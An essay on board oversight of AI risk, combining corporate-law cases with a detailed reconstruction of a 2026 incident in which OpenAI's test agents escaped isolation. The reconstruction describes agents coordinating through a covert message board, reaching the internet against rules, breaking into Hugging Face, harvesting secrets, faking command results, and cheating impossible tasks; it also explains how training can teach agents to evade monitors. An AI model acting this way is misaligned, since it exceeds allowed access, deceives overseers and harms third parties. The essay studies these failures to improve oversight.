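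Their more interesting objection is that the other directors may defer to the expert, stop challenging management on AI and have less reason to learn about it themselves. Whether deference does harm depends on how much the others know. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an expert reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time and eight other directors each do so 60% of the time. If everyone follows the expert, the board is right 80% of the time. If all nine vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time, so deferring does no harm. Now suppose the eight learn enough to be right 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 91% of the time, and a board that still followed its expert would be right 11 percentage points less often.

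This supports the recommendation of Gesser and colleagues that every director should have basic AI literacy. But this result depends on directors making independent errors, and they mostly read the same papers from the same managers. If the eight are always right or wrong together, they outvote the expert whenever they disagree, and the board is right only 70% of the time, so it would do better to defer to the expert. The objection is therefore strong for a board whose members have different sources of information, and weak for one that depends on a single quarterly report. The expert reads that report too, so deferring helps only if he or she can see what is wrong with it.

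Gesser and colleagues suggest that boards without an expert can rely on managers and outside advisers. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers or carefully chosen experts, within those people's competence. This protects directors from liability, but the information they receive may still be wrong. Directors can reasonably rely on the chief technology officer to learn how the company uses AI, but much less so to learn whether that officer has made a mistake. An outside adviser has less of their own work to defend, but normally has no vote and sees what the company agrees to show.

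In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Kourabas and Tsang argue that the law should ensure boards have AI expertise, through either directors or advisers. They also want boards to have expertise in the matter being decided, so a hospital board would need someone who understands emergency medicine as well as someone who understands the model. One designated AI expert would seldom have both kinds of expertise.

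An expert may also be too close to the people he or she oversees. Tung describes a study by Hwang and Kim (2009) of Fortune 100 boards between 1996 and 2005. They called a director socially dependent if he or she had at least two of the following in common with the chief executive: university, military service, home region, academic discipline and industry. Boards with a majority of formally independent directors did not pay the chief executive significantly less than other boards. Where a majority was socially independent as well, total pay averaged $3.3 million less, against an overall average of $12.8 million.

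A machine-learning researcher on the board of an AI company run by someone from the same field would count as dependent under Hwang and Kim's definition, because the two share a discipline and an industry. Hwang and Kim studied pay, which is very different from safety, and they did not study AI experts. Still, the kind of background that lets a director follow a technical argument also seems to make directors more lenient.

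### The experts on OpenAI's committee

OpenAI is one of the few companies for which AI is clearly fundamental enough to justify expert directors, and it has appointed them. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs its Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay a model's release. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), joined the nonprofit board and the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

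Christiano was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, so he knows the company as well as the subject. On the timing of his employment alone, he would pass the usual US stock-exchange test of independence, which looks back three years, but he would fail the test Hwang and Kim used, which excludes all former employees. His writing does not suggest that he would be lenient, however. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these are subjective estimates. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

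Christiano's statement also suggests what he might ask. He worries that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents by rewarding them for results, could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Suppose managers tell the committee that a monitoring program flagged 80 runs for breaking the rules before a round of training and only 40 afterwards, out of a million runs each time. Most directors would welcome the news, but someone with Christiano's background could ask whether the training had penalised the agent for being flagged, because an agent can avoid the penalty either by obeying the rules or by evading the monitor.

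The figures fit both explanations. If the monitor still catches 80% of violations, the true number has fallen from 100 to 50, and 10 went unflagged in the second million runs. If the agent has learned to hide violations, so that the monitor now catches only 40%, there are still 100, and 60 went unflagged. Even an expert director can't tell from the report which is true, so somebody has to look for the unflagged violations in the logs.

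The logs alone would also be insufficient, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would probably contain no violations in either case. The committee would need to talk to engineers who know which tasks gave the agent an opportunity to break the rules and whether its behaviour has seemed odd lately. Written reports rarely include such impressions. Expert directors have an advantage in these conversations because the engineers don't have to simplify and the directors can tell when an answer is evasive.

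The Medicare breach is a simpler example of the same limit. Kolter or Christiano would have understood immediately why stolen credentials matter. But they would have needed to read the record of the run, or hear from someone who had, to discover that OpenAI's first email was wrong about the credentials.

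## What did each level know before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Expert directors still depend on the information that reaches them. At OpenAI in 2026, the early signs of a serious problem did not even reach the people who led the first response to it. On 8 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents behave in related ways in late May and late June.

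The main source is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, in which the company describes its own conduct. OpenAI timed many of the agents' actions to the minute but often left out which people knew about them. It said it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

OpenAI intended many of its agents to work alone and without internet access. They shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and in May some of them began leaving each other messages there. OpenAI calls this the message board. The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability.

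### From the first observation to the alert

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the message board | Nobody, as far as anyone has reported |
| Around 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who recognise the message board |
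| 5 July | Responders open an incident after the shared service fails | Incident leaders, who are unaware of the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI does not say who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as anyone has reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | Staff learn of the intrusion but not of their agents' part in it |
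| 19 July | Another alert leads responders to stop the tests | Responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | Responders |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | The board's Safety and Security Committee, by this date at the latest |

There were 40 days between 26 May and 5 July, and 54 days between 26 May and the alert that led to containment. OpenAI dates the team's observation only to "around the same time" as 26 May, so both figures could be off by a few days.

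The Medicare breach went unnoticed, possibly also for 54 days. In this case somebody noticed at the start, so triage and escalation took up most of the 54 days.

The agents had started before 26 May. According to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found in September that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May. They had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to look for a way in. Researchers found no sign that the agents succeeded at that point. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what OpenAI's report described, so the official record may still be incomplete.

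Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI seems to have missed the probing on 13 May, but staff saw the behaviour in late May and June, and the agents still carried on.

### The team that noticed in late May

The team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not named the team or said what the team did next. The team may have told no one, or told someone who did not act on it.

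Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. Saying that the company knew hides a gap that needs explaining, because one team knew but the people who led the response in July did not.

It is also unclear what the team had the authority to stop. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. If the team could pause the training it was watching, late May was a good time to do it. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes been rewarded in training for results they got by tampering with their surroundings. Over one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, such probing increased, and so did the more serious kinds of forbidden communication. A pause in May might have changed what that model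 learned, but stopping a test in July could not.

However, the signs look clearer now than they probably did then. Agents often find unintended shortcuts, and OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees involves looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files. A team that reported every shortcut would overwhelm its managers. Internet access is easier to judge because OpenAI had forbidden it in these runs. If a rule had sent every breach of that ban to the security staff, the team would not have had to guess how serious this one was.

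OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, it writes that they "should have" and admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

### The on-call staff on 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network for open connections. On-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test. They recognised that the agents were using the shared service as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

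Distance is hard to blame here, because the staff were looking at a live system, had the relevant technical skills, and understood at least part of what the agents were doing. The test was still running, so a correction was possible. A mistaken stop would only have delayed an evaluation.

OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that network scanning looks normal in a hacking test. An agent attacking its assigned target may set off the same alert as one attacking the company's own service, and staff who expect attacks may not check the target. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before the alert, and they kept using it until 4 July. OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff knew about this access.

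It also doesn't say who received their advice. If someone more senior made the decision, that person probably relied on the subordinates' assessment, as the Australian minister did when her officials rated the Medicare breach "low".

### The incident leaders on 5 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the shared service made it fail. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC.

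They repaired the service quickly. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after they opened the incident, and OpenAI reported the weakness to the vendor that day. Tests resumed on 7 July.

But OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They repaired the service without dealing with the behaviour of the agents that had broken it. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. The rebuild had wiped the old message board, but the agents had made a new one by that afternoon.

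The leaders lacked this knowledge even though it was not hard to obtain. On-call staff had recognised the message board only eight days earlier, while doing similar work, and another team had seen it in May. The responders had also preserved the old service's storage, which probably still contained the messages. This fits Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy well, since each group had some of the information and nobody had the job of combining it.

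If the leaders had known about the message board, they might have seen that closing one weakness was not enough, because when agents share discoveries, only one agent has to find the next way out. The leaders could then have kept the tests paused until they had dealt with the agents' communication. But the on-call staff had known about the board in June and had not thought it a reason to stop, so the leaders might have restarted the tests anyway.

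### What the executives heard

Executives seem to have received a different kind of warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report of 29 September by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

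The Times reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than recollection alone. But the employees spoke anonymously, and Marcus is a critic of the industry who wants OpenAI's management replaced. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they do not show that any executive knew about the message board.

Still, the employees had identified the right gap. OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its most important training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. Executives could have ordered their use there, or delayed the tests until the programs were ready, though this would have taken computing power and time.

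If the Times account is right, the warning reached the executives. They had less detail than the employees, but in the reported reply, a superior put the release date first and did not question whether the employees were correct. Better reporting lines would not have changed that answer, though a superior who cared more about monitoring than the date might have.

OpenAI has not disclosed when its executives learned of the sightings in May and June. It says only that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership once it had identified the scope of the attack.

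### When did the Safety and Security Committee learn of it?

No source gives the date when the committee first heard about any of these events. The earliest mention of the committee is in OpenAI's first public account of the attack, dated 21 July, which states that the company was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls over its research systems (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a company statement of 24 July that the committee was overseeing a review. The technical report describes the committee's role but gives no date.

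The committee therefore knew something by 21 July, 56 days after the team's observation and two days after the alert. It may have heard earlier about the failure of the shared service, but nobody has published evidence of that. Zico Kolter chaired the committee at the time, and Paul Christiano had not yet joined it. Even if the members had known earlier, their power to delay a release would have been of little direct use, because the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

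The committee first appears in the record after responders had started containment. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores.

The alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems and had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Three days earlier, Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI's logs, had announced that an AI agent had broken in. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI recognised its own role only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI.

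On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and found the address of OpenAI's shared service. It might well have traced the attack to OpenAI even without the second alert.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Four days later it was still shutting down an overlooked version from the same family. At that stage a committee had time to ask whether the shutdown was complete.

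### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer might catch them cheating.

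The agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour for over five days. No person could have read them all, but reading the first few would have revealed that supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other.

A small sample of the agents' records would probably have shown the same thing. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 3% of them. A random sample of 100 records would then have had about a 95% chance of including at least one:

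1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so people would have needed software to search even 100 of them. But the number of records did not make the problem undetectable. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. Those researchers were the operating team, and OpenAI does not report that any of them noticed the attack while it was happening.

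Wijk and colleagues could not investigate what people knew. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their seven questions were all about the agents, their instructions and the test. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the team's observation in late May. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the questions covered how staff reacted to it. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

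OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They checked its work where they could and found errors, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

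According to The Decoder, METR wants a fuller inquiry in which independent investigators ask whether particular training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would fix it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. These questions are mostly about the model. Investigators would also have to interview the on-call staff and read what they wrote at the time to establish why they let the run continue.

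### The dismissals in October

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents both sides.

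OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. Korbak says the company told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the company objected to her accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

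In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and describe current employees as "afraid to speak".

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer has good reasons for rules that protect information about unreleased models and its security weaknesses, and a person can break those rules while doing useful safety work. The dismissals came months after the attack, so they can't explain why earlier warnings failed, but they may affect later ones. The emails to executives depended on employees willing to raise an unwelcome subject. Colleagues who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three can't tell which conduct to avoid, so even if the reasons were sound, some may decide it is safest to say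 nothing.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The claim is true only if the monitoring would have flagged something before 04:38 on 10 July.

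The timing in OpenAI's claim is plausible, because the agents had already done plenty that could be flagged by then. They had reached the internet about 76 hours before the breach and restarted the message board about 60 hours before it. They had also broken into a program run by a customer of another cloud company. Many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was unauthorised.

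The test behind it is weak, however. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. A monitor adjusted to recognise one attack should do well on that attack. It would be more convincing if the monitor caught a different kind of misbehaviour that its designers had not seen beforehand.

OpenAI also does not give the monitor's false alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly paged staff about 0.5% of 40,000 agents, it would raise 200 false alarms, which would take 100 hours to check at 30 minutes each. Staff might then become less careful, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent did after 50 permission requests.

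The agents could interfere with some of their records too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked the results of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, though every case they saw was a small trial. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different copy or if OpenAI did not count these trials. To fake results, agents first had to take steps that the transcripts recorded, so a monitor might still have caught those steps, but future agents may write less openly about the faking.

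Paging the security team would not by itself have stopped the agents. On 27 June, an alert reached the right people, and they let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because staff no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it. But people who regard network scans as a normal part of a hacking test could still decide that an alert is false.

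No outsider has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover how well safeguards worked.

### Which failures came from distance?

The missed opportunities can be set against the time that remained before the intrusion:

| Opportunity | Time before 11 July | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails to executives | Months before the attack; exact date unknown | Pressure to release on time, according to the Times |
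| The team's observation | About 46 days | Unknown, because OpenAI has not said whether the team reported it |
| The alert on 27 June | 14 days | The judgement of staff who had seen the message board |
| The restart on 7 July | 4 days | Leaders did not know what colleagues had seen |
| The agents' activity from 8 July | About 3 days | OpenAI had not put its monitors on these tests |

The advice of 27 June was a failure at the level closest to the system. The lack of monitoring during the attack was too, at least in its immediate effect, because the researchers running the test had no tool to show them what their agents were doing. Someone more senior may have decided to leave the tests unmonitored, and the emails suggest that executives had a chance to reverse that decision.

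The restart is the clearest failure caused by distance, and the distance was only in information. The incident leaders had technical expertise and acted within hours, but they didn't know what colleagues in other teams knew. Those colleagues were probably not far below them. A shorter route from the engineers to the board would have helped the leaders only if somebody on that route had also told them.

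We can't measure how far the committee was from events without knowing what it heard and when. If the incident leaders had sent it an honest summary on 7 July, they could have written that an intruder had taken over an internal service, that they had rebuilt it within a day and told the vendor about the weakness, and that tests had resumed. As far as they knew, this would have been true and complete. A director would have had little reason to object unless he or she asked whether anyone had seen the agents do something like this before.

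## What can a board correct that an operating team cannot?

The honest summary of 7 July would have given OpenAI's directors little reason to stop the tests. But according to the Times, executives had put release dates ahead of employees' worries about monitoring. The on-call staff could argue against that choice, but overruling it took someone above the executives, such as the directors.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, judging by tests the company ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. No outsider has confirmed this, and OpenAI had deliberately run the original test without some of its safeguards. If the company is right, its engineers already had the means to prevent the attack, but somebody had to insist on comparable protection for the tests, even if that caused a delay.

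### Changing what produces the faults

An operating team mostly corrects faults as they appear. Suppose a company's agents commit 100 serious faults a month because their training rewards only finished tasks. The team catches 40 of them, so 60 get through. If the company changes the reward, the number of faults halves, and the team still catches 40% of them, 30 get through. Without changing the reward, the team would have to catch 70 of the 100 to get the same result.

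Operating teams can rarely change their targets, because somebody else sets them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests. A reviewer there could have read each pull request more slowly, but would then have fallen further behind the goal.

If an operating team's target is causing a problem, executives can change it without asking the board, and usually they should. The case for involving the board is strongest when the cause is the executives' own budget, release date or pay. A board typically approves the budget, sets the chief executive's pay and has the power to dismiss them. If the chief executive's bonus depends on launching a model by October, nobody below the board can remove that condition.

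Directors are removed from daily work, so they are also under less pressure to meet a launch deadline. A delay may waste months of an engineer's work and annoy their colleagues, whereas a director usually loses nothing comparable. But directors who own shares may still lose money if a delay lowers the share price, and a director who approved the launch plan may not want to admit later that it was a mistake.

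A board can also see patterns across teams. Suppose a company runs 12 AI products, and each team averages one unexplained fault every two quarters. A team that sees one this quarter has no reason for alarm, because chance alone would produce at least one about 39% of the time. If all 12 teams see one this quarter, the company has 12 faults instead of the expected six. Chance would produce 12 or more only about 2% of the time, so the faults may share a cause, such as an update from the same vendor.

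No single team could notice this pattern, but a central safety group could notice it just as well as a board could, and sooner. The need for a wider view is therefore a reason to have some level of oversight above the teams, but not necessarily a board. A board adds the power to act on the pattern when the remedy would require executives to give up something they want.

### The right to decide and control of the decision

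A board can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each look into a set of possible projects, some of which would be disastrous. The superior learns enough to choose with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she would rather trust him than choose blindly or do nothing. His favourite is also hers with probability α. If her favourite is worth B to her and any other recommendation is worth nothing, her expected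 benefit, before the cost of research, is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose a board can check 20% of proposals properly (E = 0.2), managers are informed about 90% (e = 0.9), and the two sides want the same thing 70% of the time (α = 0.7). The board decides for itself in 20% of cases and approves what managers recommend in another 72%. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to go ahead. A reader of the minutes would see the board approving everything and could not tell which decisions it had made itself and which it had left to the managers.

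The directors have good reason to approve these proposals, because doing so gets them 70.4% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 20% if they rejected everything they could not check. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority, and both apply to part-time directors reviewing a launch in its final week. The limits of time, information and composition that Kourabas and Tsang describe would all tend to keep E low.

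If a board checks more, managers may also investigate their proposals less thoroughly. The subordinate's reward for doing research depends on how often his recommendation decides the matter, which is (1 − E). If the board raises E from 0.2 to 0.6, that reward halves. Aghion and Tirole therefore see a trade-off between the subordinate's initiative and the superior's control.

With a dangerous AI system, however, a bad recommendation can be much worse than worthless, so approving it unchecked may no longer be sensible. Suppose a release is worth 10 if the model is safe and costs 100 if it isn't. If p is the probability that managers are right when they call it safe, the board should approve only if:

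10p − 100(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.91

Even if a board cannot examine the model, it should approve a release if it trusts its managers to be right 95% of the time, and refuse if it puts the figure at 85%. Directors can therefore use their formal authority without becoming experts on the model. They need a reasonable estimate of how often managers have been right before, and they need to hold the release by default until somebody makes the case for it.

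### What Delaware law asks of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have spent thirty years working out what directors must do to oversee a company, starting with the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement because he thought the case against the directors was weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists.

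Under the Delaware Supreme Court's restatement of *Caremark* in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders can prove a breach in either of two ways. They can show that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that the directors had one and consciously failed to monitor it. A legal commentary on Mondaq that applies *Caremark* to AI mistakenly joins these with "and", which would require shareholders to prove both. Either is hard to prove. Under the standard the commentary quotes, "only a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight is enough, so a careless board is unlikely to be liable.

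The commentary describes a company whose staff ask an AI tool to draft answers for an earnings call. One answer misstates how far the company complies with disclosure rules, nobody checks it, and regulators open an inquiry. Under *Caremark*, a court would ask whether the directors had arranged to hear about problems with the company's use of AI, and what they did about the problems they heard of, rather than why they failed to spot the wrong sentence.

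In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court showed that having some compliance staff does not replace oversight by the board. Three people died after listeria contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. The company followed some food safety rules and had inspections, but according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no process that required managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results that board minutes did not mention. The court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, and the directors had to make an effort to oversee it themselves.

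This reasoning could extend to an AI developer, since the behaviour of its models is about as central to its business as preventing listeria is to an ice cream maker's. But Delaware judges have been more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went badly. In 2009, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages. According to the Mondaq commentary, AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a reliable baseline for compliance. That fragmentation also makes it harder for shareholders to claim that directors ignored a legal duty.

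A company can partly fill this gap by publishing rules for itself. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, points out that OpenAI risks penalties under California's SB 53 if it does not comply with its own Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. A breach could therefore be a legal problem that directors have to hear about. The group also complains that the framework is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and applies largely to models used outside the company. If so, it would do less to make directors watch internal tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack.

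### What Boeing's board received

The September 2021 ruling on Boeing is the most detailed account of what a board can fail to learn. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Years earlier, a test had indicated that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault could lose the aircraft.

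Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn was deciding whether the shareholders' case could go ahead, so she took their detailed allegations as true without a trial. Many of these came from Boeing's own board papers. The shareholders alleged that the directors heard about the aircraft's production, schedule and sales, but had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. They also alleged that managers reported on safety when they chose to, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board.

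The company lacked a reporting system, which the board could have created at a single meeting. An engineer who knew about the sensor could not have required managers to put safety on the board's agenda. Nobody argued that the directors should have found the software fault themselves.

Zurn also treated the first crash as a warning that the directors ignored. They first held a call about it 25 days later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, they decided to postpone their own investigation. The second crash came in March, 132 days after the first. That left the board time to act, since one that met every 6.5 weeks would have had two or three ordinary meetings in between. It could have pressed for the aircraft to be grounded until Boeing had explained the first crash.

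Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, let shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. After the second 737 MAX crash, the board set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety and, in December 2019, dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, though it had the power to do both before the first crash.

In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that corporate officers, like directors, must oversee the company in good faith, usually within their own area. The case concerned McDonald's former head of human resources and complaints of sexual harassment. An officer who sees a serious warning must deal with it or report it upwards. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's head of security would have to report signs that agents were escaping from tests, though no court has yet decided such a case.

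In March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to warnings with new policies and training. He did not require the response to have worked. A board can therefore meet its legal duty without correcting the problem, so winning in court is weak evidence of good oversight.

### Who has the last word at OpenAI?

OpenAI goes further than Delaware law requires by giving directors a specific power over releases, but press accounts disagree about who makes the final decision. Stokel-Walker writes that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, says Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee has authority to halt any release it considers unsafe. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with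 California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett likewise expects a "pretty active role" for the committee.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets a board committee overrule the chief executive's decision to release a model. The attorney general negotiated it when OpenAI moved its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Nothing in the memorandum lets the committee order a release that the chief executive opposes.

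Press reports probably disagree about who has the final say because they rely on different documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework points to the chief executive, while the memorandum points to the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, before the restructuring.

It is unclear whether a release has to wait for the committee. Paragraph 11 describes a veto, which the committee has to use before the release happens. But under paragraph 9 the committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which seems to mean that the company needs its consent. This is the difference between levels six and five on the old scale of automation. It matters a great deal for a busy committee, because if the committee misses a problem, the release goes ahead under a veto but waits under an approval right.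 The details are in a contract between the nonprofit and the company that OpenAI has not made public.

The committee's power before release is also uncertain. Paragraph 9 covers the company's safety practices in both developing and deploying models, so the committee might claim authority over dangerous tests. But the strongest measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release, which would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

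The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives everything the company regularly sends to that board and any other safety information the board gets. This provision does not give him information about problems that managers haven't reported to the company's board.

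Paragraph 13 also requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if they disagree. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company. The committee can formally overrule the chief executive, but its members are part-time directors and it may have no staff of its own to check what he proposes.

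Another weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also serve on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second. Paul Christiano's appointment that month seems to meet the condition, because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the nonprofit wanted to replace the company's board, its other directors would still, in effect, have to remove themselves.

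The directors also have a financial reason to hesitate before halting a model. The nonprofit holds 26% of the company, and Not For Private Gain values this stake at close to $200 billion. If halting an important model cut the company's value by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $20 billion that it could have given away. The directors are not allowed to weigh shareholders' profits when they decide on safety, but Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

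### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, gives an outside body power over who sits on its board rather than over releases. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to the prospectus that Stokel-Walker cites, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they control the election of the other three.

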